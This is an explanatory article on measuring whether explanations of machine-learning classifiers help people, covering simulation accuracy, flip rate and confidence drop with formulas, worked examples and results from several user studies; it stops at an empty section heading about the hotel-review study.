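# Measuring whether explanations help users: simulation accuracy, flip rate and confidence drop

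## What the three measures are and how they are computed

Researchers use simulation accuracy, flip rate and confidence drop to test whether an explanation of a machine-learning model helps the people who read it. Simulation accuracy is how often people correctly predict the model's output. The other two measures come from a task in which people edit an input to try to change the model's answer. Flip rate is how often they succeed, and confidence drop is how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. Researchers compare the scores of people who have seen explanations with those of people who have not.

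An explanation method produces an account of why a model gave an output, such as highlighted words, rules, similar examples or a few sentences of text. Developers often say their methods improve understanding, but they seldom test this. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) tested their method on people. They looked for signs of human testing only in titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some studies, but even ten times as many would be only 7% of the papers. Many of the 128 asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

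A "yes" to that question records an impression. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, separates subjective understanding, which people report, from objective understanding, which is measured by how well they do a task. Explanations had positive effects on subjective understanding and mixed effects on objective understanding. A user study therefore needs to measure performance on a task that participants can get wrong.

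### Classifiers and attributions

The three measures are best suited to classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might assign a restaurant review a probability of 0.80 for "negative" and 0.20 for "positive". The class with the highest probability is the predicted class, and that probability is the model's confidence, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong.

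Many of the explanations in these studies are attributions, which score each part of the input by its importance to the output. On text, they usually appear as highlighted words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of two attribution methods that recur in these studies. LIME makes many copies of an input with random words removed and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model, so the scores describe the classifier's behaviour near that input, not in general.

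*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. A feature's score is this total multiplied by the feature's change in value from baseline to input. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

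Mathematics does not determine which scores are the right ones to show. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two numbers. When the numbers go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the number that reached 1, since that number set the limit, while a rival method from the economics of cost-sharing gives each number half. Under both methods, the credit adds up to the full increase in the output, and the researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one. Only evidence from readers can show whether either answer helps them.

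### The tests proposed in 2017

The three measures come from a proposal in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which criticized the field for judging explanations by the standard "you'll know it when you see it". The paper sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Application-grounded evaluation gives explanations to the people who will use them in practice, such as doctors making a diagnosis. Functionally-grounded evaluation has no human participants and scores an explanation by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features it contains. Human-grounded evaluation falls between the two, with people, often laypeople, doing a simplified task. It costs less than recruiting specialists and lets the researcher control more of the conditions.

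"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests three tests for human-grounded evaluation. In binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what must change for the model to give a different, desired output.

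Forced choice measures preference, and researchers can unintentionally bias the comparison. Suh and colleagues found papers that had compared their own method with a baseline containing grammatical errors or flawed logic. Forward simulation gives simulation accuracy directly. Flip rate developed from counterfactual simulation. In the 2017 version, participants name a change, whereas in a modern editing task they make the change and the researcher runs the model on the result.

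The meaning of "counterfactual simulation" has since changed, which matters when comparing studies. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) still describes counterfactual reasoning as identifying which input changes would give a different output. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, specified the input change themselves. Their participants read rules about the food or medicine that suited an invented alien, learned that one fact about the alien's situation had changed, and judged whether the alien would now feel differently about the recommendation.

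Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the same switch for machine-learning models because asking people to predict the output on an input that someone else has edited "is more scalable than soliciting creative responses". They acknowledge that users did the editing in the original proposal, but in their introduction they describe the predictive version as if it were the 2017 test, which may have helped the newer meaning spread.

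Both meanings are in use in 2026. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, take a model that answers questions about a passage, replace the question, and score predictions of the model's new answer. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, keep the older meaning. Their participants saw six measured properties of a wine or a mushroom and moved one slider, as little as possible, to change the model's classification. The score is a simulation accuracy when the researcher chooses the changed input and the participant predicts the model's output, whereas a participant who chooses the changed input is doing an editing task.

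### The formulas

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, brought the three measures together in a study of hotel reviews. To write them down, let $x_i$ be the *i*-th of *N* inputs, $f(x_i)$ the class that the model predicts for it, and $g_i$ the participant's guess at that class. Simulation accuracy is the share of guesses that match:

$$\text{simulation accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,g_i = f(x_i)\,]$$

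The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The formula does not use the input's true class. In the predictive kind of counterfactual simulation, the researcher's edited input replaces $x_i$ and nothing else changes.

For the editing measures, let $x_i'$ be the input after the participant has edited it. Flip rate is the share of inputs on which the predicted class changes:

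$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\,]$$

Now let $c_i = f(x_i)$ be the class that the model predicted at first, and let $p(c_i \mid x)$ be the probability that it gives to this class on an input $x$. Confidence drop is the average fall in that probability:

$$\text{confidence drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\,p(c_i \mid x_i) - p(c_i \mid x_i')\,\right]$$

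The class $c_i$ has to stay the same on both sides of the subtraction. Suppose an edit changes the model's prediction for a review from 90% positive to 90% negative. The model's confidence in its current answer is 90% both times, so subtracting one from the other would give zero even though the edit reversed the output. With the class held at "positive", confidence falls from 90% to 10%, a drop of 80 percentage points. The drop can be negative, because a badly chosen edit can make the model more confident in its first answer.

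These formulas leave some choices to the researcher. People often try several edits on one input, so researchers have to specify which attempt counts as $x_i'$. They also have to limit what people may change, since someone who can replace a positive review with a negative one can change the model's output without understanding the model. And they have to decide whether to provide live feedback by showing the model's updated output and confidence while the participant edits. Arora and colleagues provided this feedback, but participants in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study had to commit to a change without seeing its result.

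### Control groups, phases and leakage

A raw score on any of these measures is weak evidence of how good the explanation is. In a user study in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), participants with explanations correctly answered 84.1% of forward-simulation questions and 75.0% of questions about how to change an input so that the output would change. But people may do well without an explanation, by using common sense or by guessing the true answer and relying on the model being right most of the time. Before Hase and Bansal showed their participants any explanations, average accuracy was already about 63% on film reviews and 71% on records of people's incomes, where blind guessing would give about 50%.

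The remedy is a control group: participants who do the same task on the same model without explanations. The effect of an explanation method on any of the measures is then

$$\text{effect} = \text{score with explanations} - \text{score of the control group}$$

and it can be negative if the explanations mislead people. Hong and Roth use the same subtraction with an automated simulator, a language model that takes the participant's place: they score its predictions with and without the explanation and report the difference.

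Some studies use each participant as their own control. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. This design removes differences between people from the comparison, which matters in a small study. But participants also see the examples twice, and some of the gain could come from that. A control group that sees everything twice without explanations would show how much.

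Most designs have a training phase, in which participants learn about the model, and a test phase, in which the researcher measures what they have learned. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 200 participants 20 training trials on charts of a quantity over time. Each chart had a highlighted region to show what a simulated AI had used. Participants guessed the AI's answer and then saw the actual one. They then completed 20 test trials without being shown the answers, and only these trials counted towards simulation accuracy.

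The highlighting stayed on during those test trials. Other researchers remove explanations from the test phase to prevent leakage, where an explanation gives away the model's output and people can predict it without understanding the model. For example, LIME's usual display includes a predicted probability, so a participant who reads "0.92 positive" doesn't need to think about the highlighted words. Hase and Bansal call forward simulation "a trivial task" under such conditions.

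Participants who can see explanations during the test may score well just by interpreting the display. Once the explanations are removed, a high score requires them to have learned something about the model that applies to new inputs, and to remember it.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a classifier labels restaurant reviews positive or negative. After a training phase with highlighted words, one participant works through five test reviews without highlights. For each review, the participant guesses the classifier's output, sees the output, and then makes one edit to try to lower the classifier's confidence.

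| Review | True class | Model's first output | Participant's guess | Guess matches model | Probability of first class after edit | Class flips | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive, 0.90 | positive | yes | 0.70 | no | 0.20 |
| 2 | negative | negative, 0.80 | positive | no | 0.45 | yes | 0.35 |
| 3 | negative | positive, 0.55 | positive | yes | 0.48 | yes | 0.07 |
| 4 | negative | negative, 0.95 | negative | yes | 0.97 | no | −0.02 |
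| 5 | negative | positive, 0.70 | negative | no | 0.60 | no | 0.10 |

The guess matches the model on reviews 1, 3 and 4, so simulation accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. The predicted class changes on reviews 2 and 3, so flip rate is 2/5, or 40%. The drops add up to 0.70, so confidence drop is 0.70/5 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

Simulation accuracy scores the participant's guess against the model's output, whatever the review's true class. On review 5, the participant correctly read the review as negative, but the model classified it as positive, so the guess counted as wrong. On review 3, the participant expected the model's mistake, and the guess counted as correct. Review 2 was a success for flip rate but not for simulation accuracy, because the participant guessed the output wrongly and then, after seeing it, found an edit that reversed it.

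Suppose a control group averages 55% simulation accuracy, a 20% flip rate and a confidence drop of 9 points on the same reviews. The effects are the differences between the scores and these averages, which are 5, 20 and 5 percentage points. Results from one person on five reviews are too few to prove anything, because someone tossing a coin would match the model on at least three of the five reviews half the time. Real studies average over many participants and inputs, and report how uncertain the difference is.

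### Measures that look similar

Research on advice from AI systems also counts changed answers, but the person's answer changes while the model's stays the same. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives "switch fraction" as the usual name for how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with a voice assistant, participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The experiment also recorded changes in the participants' own confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7.

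Flip rate measures how much the AI influences people's answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched their answer 42.9% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and they were 6.5 times as likely to switch when given a written description of which features mattered as when given no explanation. An explanation could have this effect without helping anyone predict the AI's next answer, and when the AI is wrong, switching to its answer is a mistake.

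Other scores use the formulas above but involve no participants. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) defines a "decision flip" score, in which a program deletes the word that an attribution ranks highest and checks whether the predicted class changes. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model writes the edits, and the "label flipping rate" uses the same formula as flip rate. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) uses the name "flip rate" for a score computed on images that an algorithm has altered. The counterpart of confidence drop is called comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes it as the model's score for the class it originally predicted minus its score for that class after the words picked out by the explanation are deleted.

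The deletion scores test whether the chosen words mattered to the model, and the scores for generated edits test whether a program can find a change that works. A reader may still learn nothing from the words or the edits. Baer and colleagues set the overlap between the highlighted region and the region that decided the AI's answer at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants' simulation accuracy was lower at 70% than at 100%, but lowering the overlap to 55% made no further difference.

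## The case for simulation accuracy

The argument for simulation accuracy rests on the everyday idea that someone who understands how a thing works can predict what it will do next. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs", and they value this property because it indicates that the person understands why the model gives its outputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) agree in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They give the example of a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. People consider such a model easy to interpret because they can picture how it works and use that to predict its answers. Colin and colleagues also draw on psychological research that treats explanations as helping people learn rules that hold for cases they haven't seen. Asking people for predictions on new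 inputs tests whether they have learned such rules.

"Simulatable" also has an older and stricter sense. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton suggests that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Only small models can meet this standard, and no explanation can make a large one meet it. In the behavioural sense, a person only has to predict the model's output correctly, by any method, so people can simulate a large neural network if they have learned how it tends to behave.

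In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that users' behaviour, not the model builder's intuition, should determine what counts as interpretable. In their first experiment, 998 people guessed the price a model would predict for each of 12 New York apartments, and the researchers measured simulation by the gap between the guess and the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People came closest when they could see a two-feature formula. In a later analysis, the largest errors came from people who could see the eight-feature formula, although they had the most information.

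That result fits a trade-off that Colin and colleagues describe. A complete list of a network's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use it. A simple story about the network might be easy to understand but wrong. Both would leave people unable to predict the network's outputs, so either fault would lower a single score, simulation accuracy.

The score is also objective in that it needs only the participant's guess and the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a test that depended only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of its form or whether the model's prediction was correct. Researchers still score simulation this way, as in the bird-image study in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026).

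Baer and colleagues make a more modest claim for simulation accuracy. They call the ability to predict the model's decisions "a minimal requirement" because explanations that cannot support it in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. On this view, a high score doesn't prove that an explanation is useful.

### Hase and Bansal's two tests

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. They dropped three for scoring low on the screening or answering implausibly fast, and tested ten students a second time with a different explanation method and dataset. This gave 39 user tests and 2,166 responses.

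One dataset consisted of excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The other consisted of tabular data, in this case records of people's circumstances, from which a network predicted whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In each test, a student worked with one dataset and one of five explanation methods:

- LIME listed five features with their weights.
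- Anchor gave a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always gives the same output.
- The decision boundary method showed a series of small edits leading to an input that the model classified differently.
- The prototype method showed a stored example that the model treated as most similar to the input, with up to six important features.
- The composite method combined the other four.

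Unlike the other methods, the prototype method is a classifier designed to explain itself, and it cannot be attached to an existing network. Students in the prototype condition were apparently predicting the outputs of a different model, so comparing their results with those for LIME mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the model.

In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for new inputs, studied the same examples with explanations, and predicted again. The examples showed the true labels as well as the model's outputs, and students could not look back at them while predicting. Each round of prediction had 16 or 32 inputs, depending on how much time the student had.

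The counterfactual simulation test had two rounds and no separate learning phase. In the first round, students saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output on the edited version. They did this for up to 32 inputs. In the second round, they made the same predictions again, this time with an explanation of the model's output on each original input. A program made the edits by changing one to three entries at random in the income records and replacing up to about five words in the reviews with words of similar meaning or use.

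### The reasons for the design

Hase and Bansal set four requirements, and no earlier simulation study had met all of them. They kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs, because in three earlier studies people had predicted outputs for the same items that the explanations described. In the counterfactual test, participants could see an explanation while they predicted the model's output for an edited input, but it explained the original input, whose output they already knew. They still had to work out whether the explanation's reasons applied after the edit.

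The study also included a baseline with the same examples but no explanations, since people learn something about a model just by watching what it does.

The third requirement was balance between the model's right and wrong outputs. The film-review model was right on about 81% of its test data. Suppose a student ignores the model and simply reports whether each review is positive or negative. On 32 reviews drawn at random, the model would be right on about 26, and the student would match it on all of those:

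$$\frac{26}{32} \approx 81\%$$

This student has learned nothing about the model but would outscore the real students, who averaged about 63% on film reviews before they saw explanations. An explanation that only persuaded people to trust the model would also look helpful, because participants who trusted it would give the true label more often.

Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of four kinds of input: positive reviews that the model got right, positive reviews that it got wrong, and the same two kinds of negative review. With 32 reviews there are eight of each:

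| True label | Model's output | Number of reviews | Matches if the student gives the true label | Matches if the student always says "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| positive | negative | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | negative | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **32** | **16 (50%)** | **16 (50%)** |

Both shortcuts now score no better than chance. In the counterfactual test, the edit changed the model's output half the time, so a student who always answered "no change" would also score 50%. The students knew about the balancing, and the screening test checked that they understood it. However, balancing makes the set of inputs unusual. The model makes mistakes on about a fifth of reviews but on half of those in the test, so the score measures how well people predict the model on a mix they would not meet in ordinary use.

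Finally, students had to answer every question, which stops very narrow explanations from looking better than they are. An explanation might give a rule that applies to only two of the 32 reviews. A student who could skip questions might answer only those two, get both right and score 100%. If the same student had to answer all 32 and guessed on the other 30, the expected score would be 17 out of 32, or 53%.

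### Results for the five methods

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The figure after each ± sign is the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, so a change larger than this figure is statistically distinguishable from zero at that level. The text and tabular columns each combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the forward and counterfactual columns each combine text and tabular data.

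| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
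| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

LIME improved simulation accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 points (p = .014, interval about 2 to 20). The prototype method improved it in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (p = .032, interval about 1 to 18). No other result showed a definite gain, even when four kinds of explanation were combined.

Even the two positive results need caution. The table contains 20 comparisons, though they overlap because it groups the same responses in two ways. If no explanation had any effect, about one comparison in 20 would fall below p = .05 by chance. The intervals are also too wide to show that the other methods failed. Anchor's effect on tabular data, for example, could be anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results cautiously. Later studies that found no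 gain have raised the same doubt about whether the explanations or the tests were weak.

All five changes were positive in the counterfactual test, but three were negative in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototype explanations may help only when people see them beside the input. In the forward test, students had to apply what they had learned from 16 explained examples to new inputs, without looking back at the examples.

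### Two film reviews

One counterfactual item began with the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model classified as positive. The edited version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Students had to predict whether the edit would change the model's output, which stayed positive.

LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as positive words and gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23. A student could reason that both positive words were still there and the only important negative word had been replaced by another, so the output should stay positive. The prototype method showed a lukewarm review that also depended on the word "but", and the edited sentence still resembled it. Among students shown either explanation, correct answers rose from three of six to five of six.

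The explanations did not help with another review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classified as positive. The edited version read "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the model classified it as negative. After seeing explanations, students got only seven of 13 answers right, and no explanation method improved on its first-round score.

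LIME's explanation of this review gave a baseline of 0.91 and five words with weights smaller than 0.04. The three words that the edit replaced were among them. Removing all three would lower the estimate by less than 0.12, leaving it well on the positive side, so a student who trusted the numbers would have given the wrong answer. LIME had estimated the effect of removing words, but the edit replaced them with new ones. Anchor's rule was that the output is positive when the review contains "bittersweet". The rule didn't cover reviews without that word.

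So an explanation can be accurate about why the model gave an output and still leave people unable to say what would change that output. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods must distinguish features that are sufficient for an output from features that are necessary for it. The two reviews are based on six and 13 answers, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

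### Ratings did not predict accuracy

Collecting opinions takes much less effort than running simulation tests, so Hase and Bansal checked whether opinions could replace them. Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind the model's output. LIME and the composite method got the highest ratings on both datasets. Their average ratings on tabular data were similar, at 5.36 and 5.10, but LIME raised simulation accuracy by 11.25 points and the composite method by only 0.33.

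The counterfactual test allowed a closer check of whether ratings reflected usefulness, because students rated an explanation and made a prediction on the same item. If ratings did reflect usefulness, students would have been right more often on the items whose explanations they rated highly. Moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. Both ranges include zero, and Hase and Bansal note that they did not find a link but have not proved that none exists. Even the top of each range would be a small gain for a full point on a seven-point scale.

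Other researchers have found that people's sense of their own understanding is unreliable. In *HIVE* (2021), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood an explanation method for images. On a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good", the average rating was 3.8 after the task and fell to 3.5 once people had seen how well they had done. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse. Baer and colleagues found that ratings were associated with simulation accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. This makes ratings less useful, since people who ask for them usually don't know whether the explanations are correct.

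### The participant as a "meta-predictor"

Colin and colleagues ran simulation tests on image classifiers with a much larger group of people. They call the participant a meta-predictor, someone who predicts the predictor. They objected that Hase and Bansal showed students the true labels during training, which serves no purpose and could bias their answers. They also objected that every student took the test first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

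To fix this, they left out the true labels and put each person in only one condition. Using separate groups also lets researchers compare new methods with those already tested. They gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 723 passed the screening. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, plus explanations if their group received them, and then predicted the outputs for seven new images without explanations.

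The researchers report a ratio where Hase and Bansal reported a difference. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on a test image $x$. Let $\psi^{(K)}$ be a participant who has studied *K* examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ a participant who has studied the same examples without them. The usefulness score, which they call Utility-K, is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

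The score is the simulation accuracy of the group with explanations divided by that of the group without them. A score of 1 means that explanations made no difference. The overall score uses each group's average accuracy across the three sessions. On one task, people who had seen heat maps from the Grad-CAM method scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, an average of 82.5%. The group without explanations averaged 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's score is 82.5/61.6 = 1.34.

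Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods, all of which display their scores as heat maps over the image. They showed another group heat maps that marked visually striking regions and did not depend on the model, to test whether extra pictures would help simply by holding people's attention. In the table of results, an asterisk marks a score significantly higher than that of the group without explanations.

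| Heat map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first task, people had to discover a network's bias. The network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and it misclassified half of the images they saw. Heat maps that highlighted the background made the bias much easier to notice. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, did best, while saliency maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, helped little.

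In the second task, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. Saliency maps were among the most useful explanations for this task. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because the network relied on fine details, such as veins and leaf edges, which a coarse map blurs. They did not balance these images by the model's correctness because they did not expect laypeople to know the right answers.

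The third task was to predict a network's mistakes in telling kit foxes from red foxes. The network had again misclassified half of the images. Participants scored no higher with any of the six explanation methods than the group without explanations, and they scored lower with five of them.

Colin and colleagues investigated why heat maps failed on the foxes. Measures of how faithfully a heat map reflects the model did not explain the failure, and the methods that scored best on those measures were among the least useful to people. Their explanation is that a heat map shows which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which features of those parts matter. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the network responds to their width or their pointedness. This should do most harm when the highlighted parts look alike in both classes. Across the three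 tasks, methods did tend to score lower where a computed measure of similarity was higher.

The researchers suggest that heat maps may stop being useful above some level of similarity, but one result fits this poorly. Integrated gradients had a similarity score of 0.411 on the leaves, higher than any method's score on the foxes, and it still helped people with the leaves. The idea that heat maps lack "what" information remains plausible, but three tasks are not enough to establish it. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, Fel (2024) concludes more broadly that attribution methods are good enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

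### Using the score for other explanations

The same test works for explanations that are not heat maps of single images. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a method that finds visual concepts a network relies on and shows people image fragments containing them. This method scored 1.53 on huskies and wolves and 1.15 on leaves, higher than any of the heat maps. It scored 0.87 on the foxes.

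A later rerun shows how much such scores depend on the details of a study. *VisionLogic* (2025) presents another concept-based method and reports a new version of the test with 465 people. CRAFT now scored 0.89 on huskies and wolves, meaning people did worse with its explanations than without any. The new version used different images, recruited participants from another site, and showed CRAFT's concepts as boxes drawn on the images. Any of these changes could have contributed to the drop. In both papers, the researchers' own method scored highest on this task, which is a reason to want tests by people with no method of their own to promote.

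The rerun also shows that ratios from different tasks are hard to compare. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the highest possible score is 1 divided by the accuracy of the group without explanations. That group averaged about 60% on the original foxes, which allowed scores of up to about 1.67. The rerun replaced the leaves with otters and beavers, and people without explanations predicted the network's output about 89% of the time, so the maximum was only 1.12. The new method's 1.10 on that task was close to this maximum, although it looks much less impressive than Grad-CAM's 1.34 on huskies and wolves. Researchers can avoid this misunderstanding by reporting both accuracies with the ratio.

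### Weaknesses that its users concede

Forward simulation strains memory. Some students told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned until the prediction phase. A low score could therefore mean that an explanation was uninformative or that people forgot it. Colin and colleagues addressed this by keeping the current session's five training examples available during the test. Leaving the explanations on screen too would reduce the strain further, but researchers would then have to deal with leakage.

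The counterfactual test avoids the memory problem but needs edited inputs, and programs produce odd ones, such as a film review containing the phrase "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal defend using such sentences because the model will still respond to them, and they want to assess all of its behaviour. But a participant's knowledge of ordinary film reviews helps little with such text, so the results may not apply to natural edits.

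Comparing methods fairly is also difficult. Hase and Bansal gave every student the same number of examples and let them read at their own pace, so a longer explanation could take more of a student's time. Researchers could equally well fix the reading time, and the ranking of methods might change. LIME and Anchor also include procedures for choosing a small set of examples that covers a wide range of the model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal did not use these procedures because the other methods had no equivalent, and this may have lowered the scores of LIME and Anchor in the forward test.

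Colin and colleagues add that their score doesn't account for expertise, and that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for a specialist. They also used only two-class tasks, to keep the mental effort manageable. Human tests cost more than automatic ones, but they estimate that testing one method on one task cost only about $50.

A correct prediction also does not show how the person made it. Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used, and some of those who accurately predicted its decisions described the wrong pattern.

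## The case for editing tasks: flip rate and confidence drop

To justify editing tasks, Arora and colleagues argue that predicting a whole model is too hard after a few examples, but that people may have learned some of its associations. For example, someone might learn that a classifier of hotel reviews is more likely to output "fake" when a review contains the word "Chicago". Knowing this doesn't help them predict the output for a review that never mentions Chicago, and in a review that does, the other words may outweigh it. An editing task lets people use the associations they know and ignore the rest.

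The argument is easiest to see with a linear classifier. Let $x_j$ be the amount of word *j* in a review, $w_j$ the weight that the model gives to the word, and $b$ a constant. The model adds up the weighted words and converts the total, $s$, into a probability:

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad p(\text{fake}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The output is "fake" when $s$ is above zero, so a participant predicting the output has to judge the sign of the whole sum. To lower the model's confidence, the participant only has to find and delete one word with a positive weight, or add one with a negative weight. In an invented example, a review has a total of 1.2, so the model gives it a 77% chance of being fake. "Chicago" contributes 0.8 and "husband" 0.5. A participant who knows about only these two words can delete both, which lowers the total to −0.1 and the probability to 48%, flipping the output with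 a confidence drop of 29 points. The same participant could not have worked out from those two words whether the original total was above zero.

### Reviews that people cannot judge

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected the original hotel reviews for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They took 400 genuine five-star reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid 400 people a dollar each to write a fake one. They asked these writers to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a convincing review. A later release added negative reviews, for a total of 1,600. Arora and colleagues trained two classifiers on this collection to tell genuine reviews from fakes.

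The first classifier was a logistic regression, a linear model like the one above. It ignores word order and gives each word a single weight. The second was BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large amount of text, which Arora and colleagues trained further on the reviews. The logistic regression was right on 87.8% of reviews and BERT on 89.8%.

Arora and colleagues' estimate of about 60% for human accuracy is rough. In the 2011 study, three student volunteers judged 160 reviews and scored 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1%. Only the first volunteer did significantly better than chance, and the second labelled fewer than 12% of the reviews as fake.

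This weakness makes the reviews useful for testing explanations. Hase and Bansal had to balance their film reviews so that people could not score well just by giving the true label. With hotel reviews, that shortcut gains very little. Someone who is right about 60% of reviews, and whose errors have nothing to do with BERT's, will match BERT when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.6 \times 0.898 + 0.4 \times 0.102 \approx 0.58$$

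A simulation accuracy of about 58% is therefore what people might reach by judging the reviews themselves and learning nothing about the model.

People also have few preconceptions about which words matter. In the classifier that Ott and colleagues trained, "Chicago", "luxury", "vacation" and "my husband" were among the strongest signs of a fake review, while "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small" were among the signs of a genuine one. Ott and colleagues suggest that people who invent a hotel stay struggle to make up spatial details, and write instead about things outside the hotel, such as why they were travelling and with whom. Few readers would guess that "husband" counts against a review, so participants who edit such words have probably learned something from the explanations or the model's responses.

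### What the participants did

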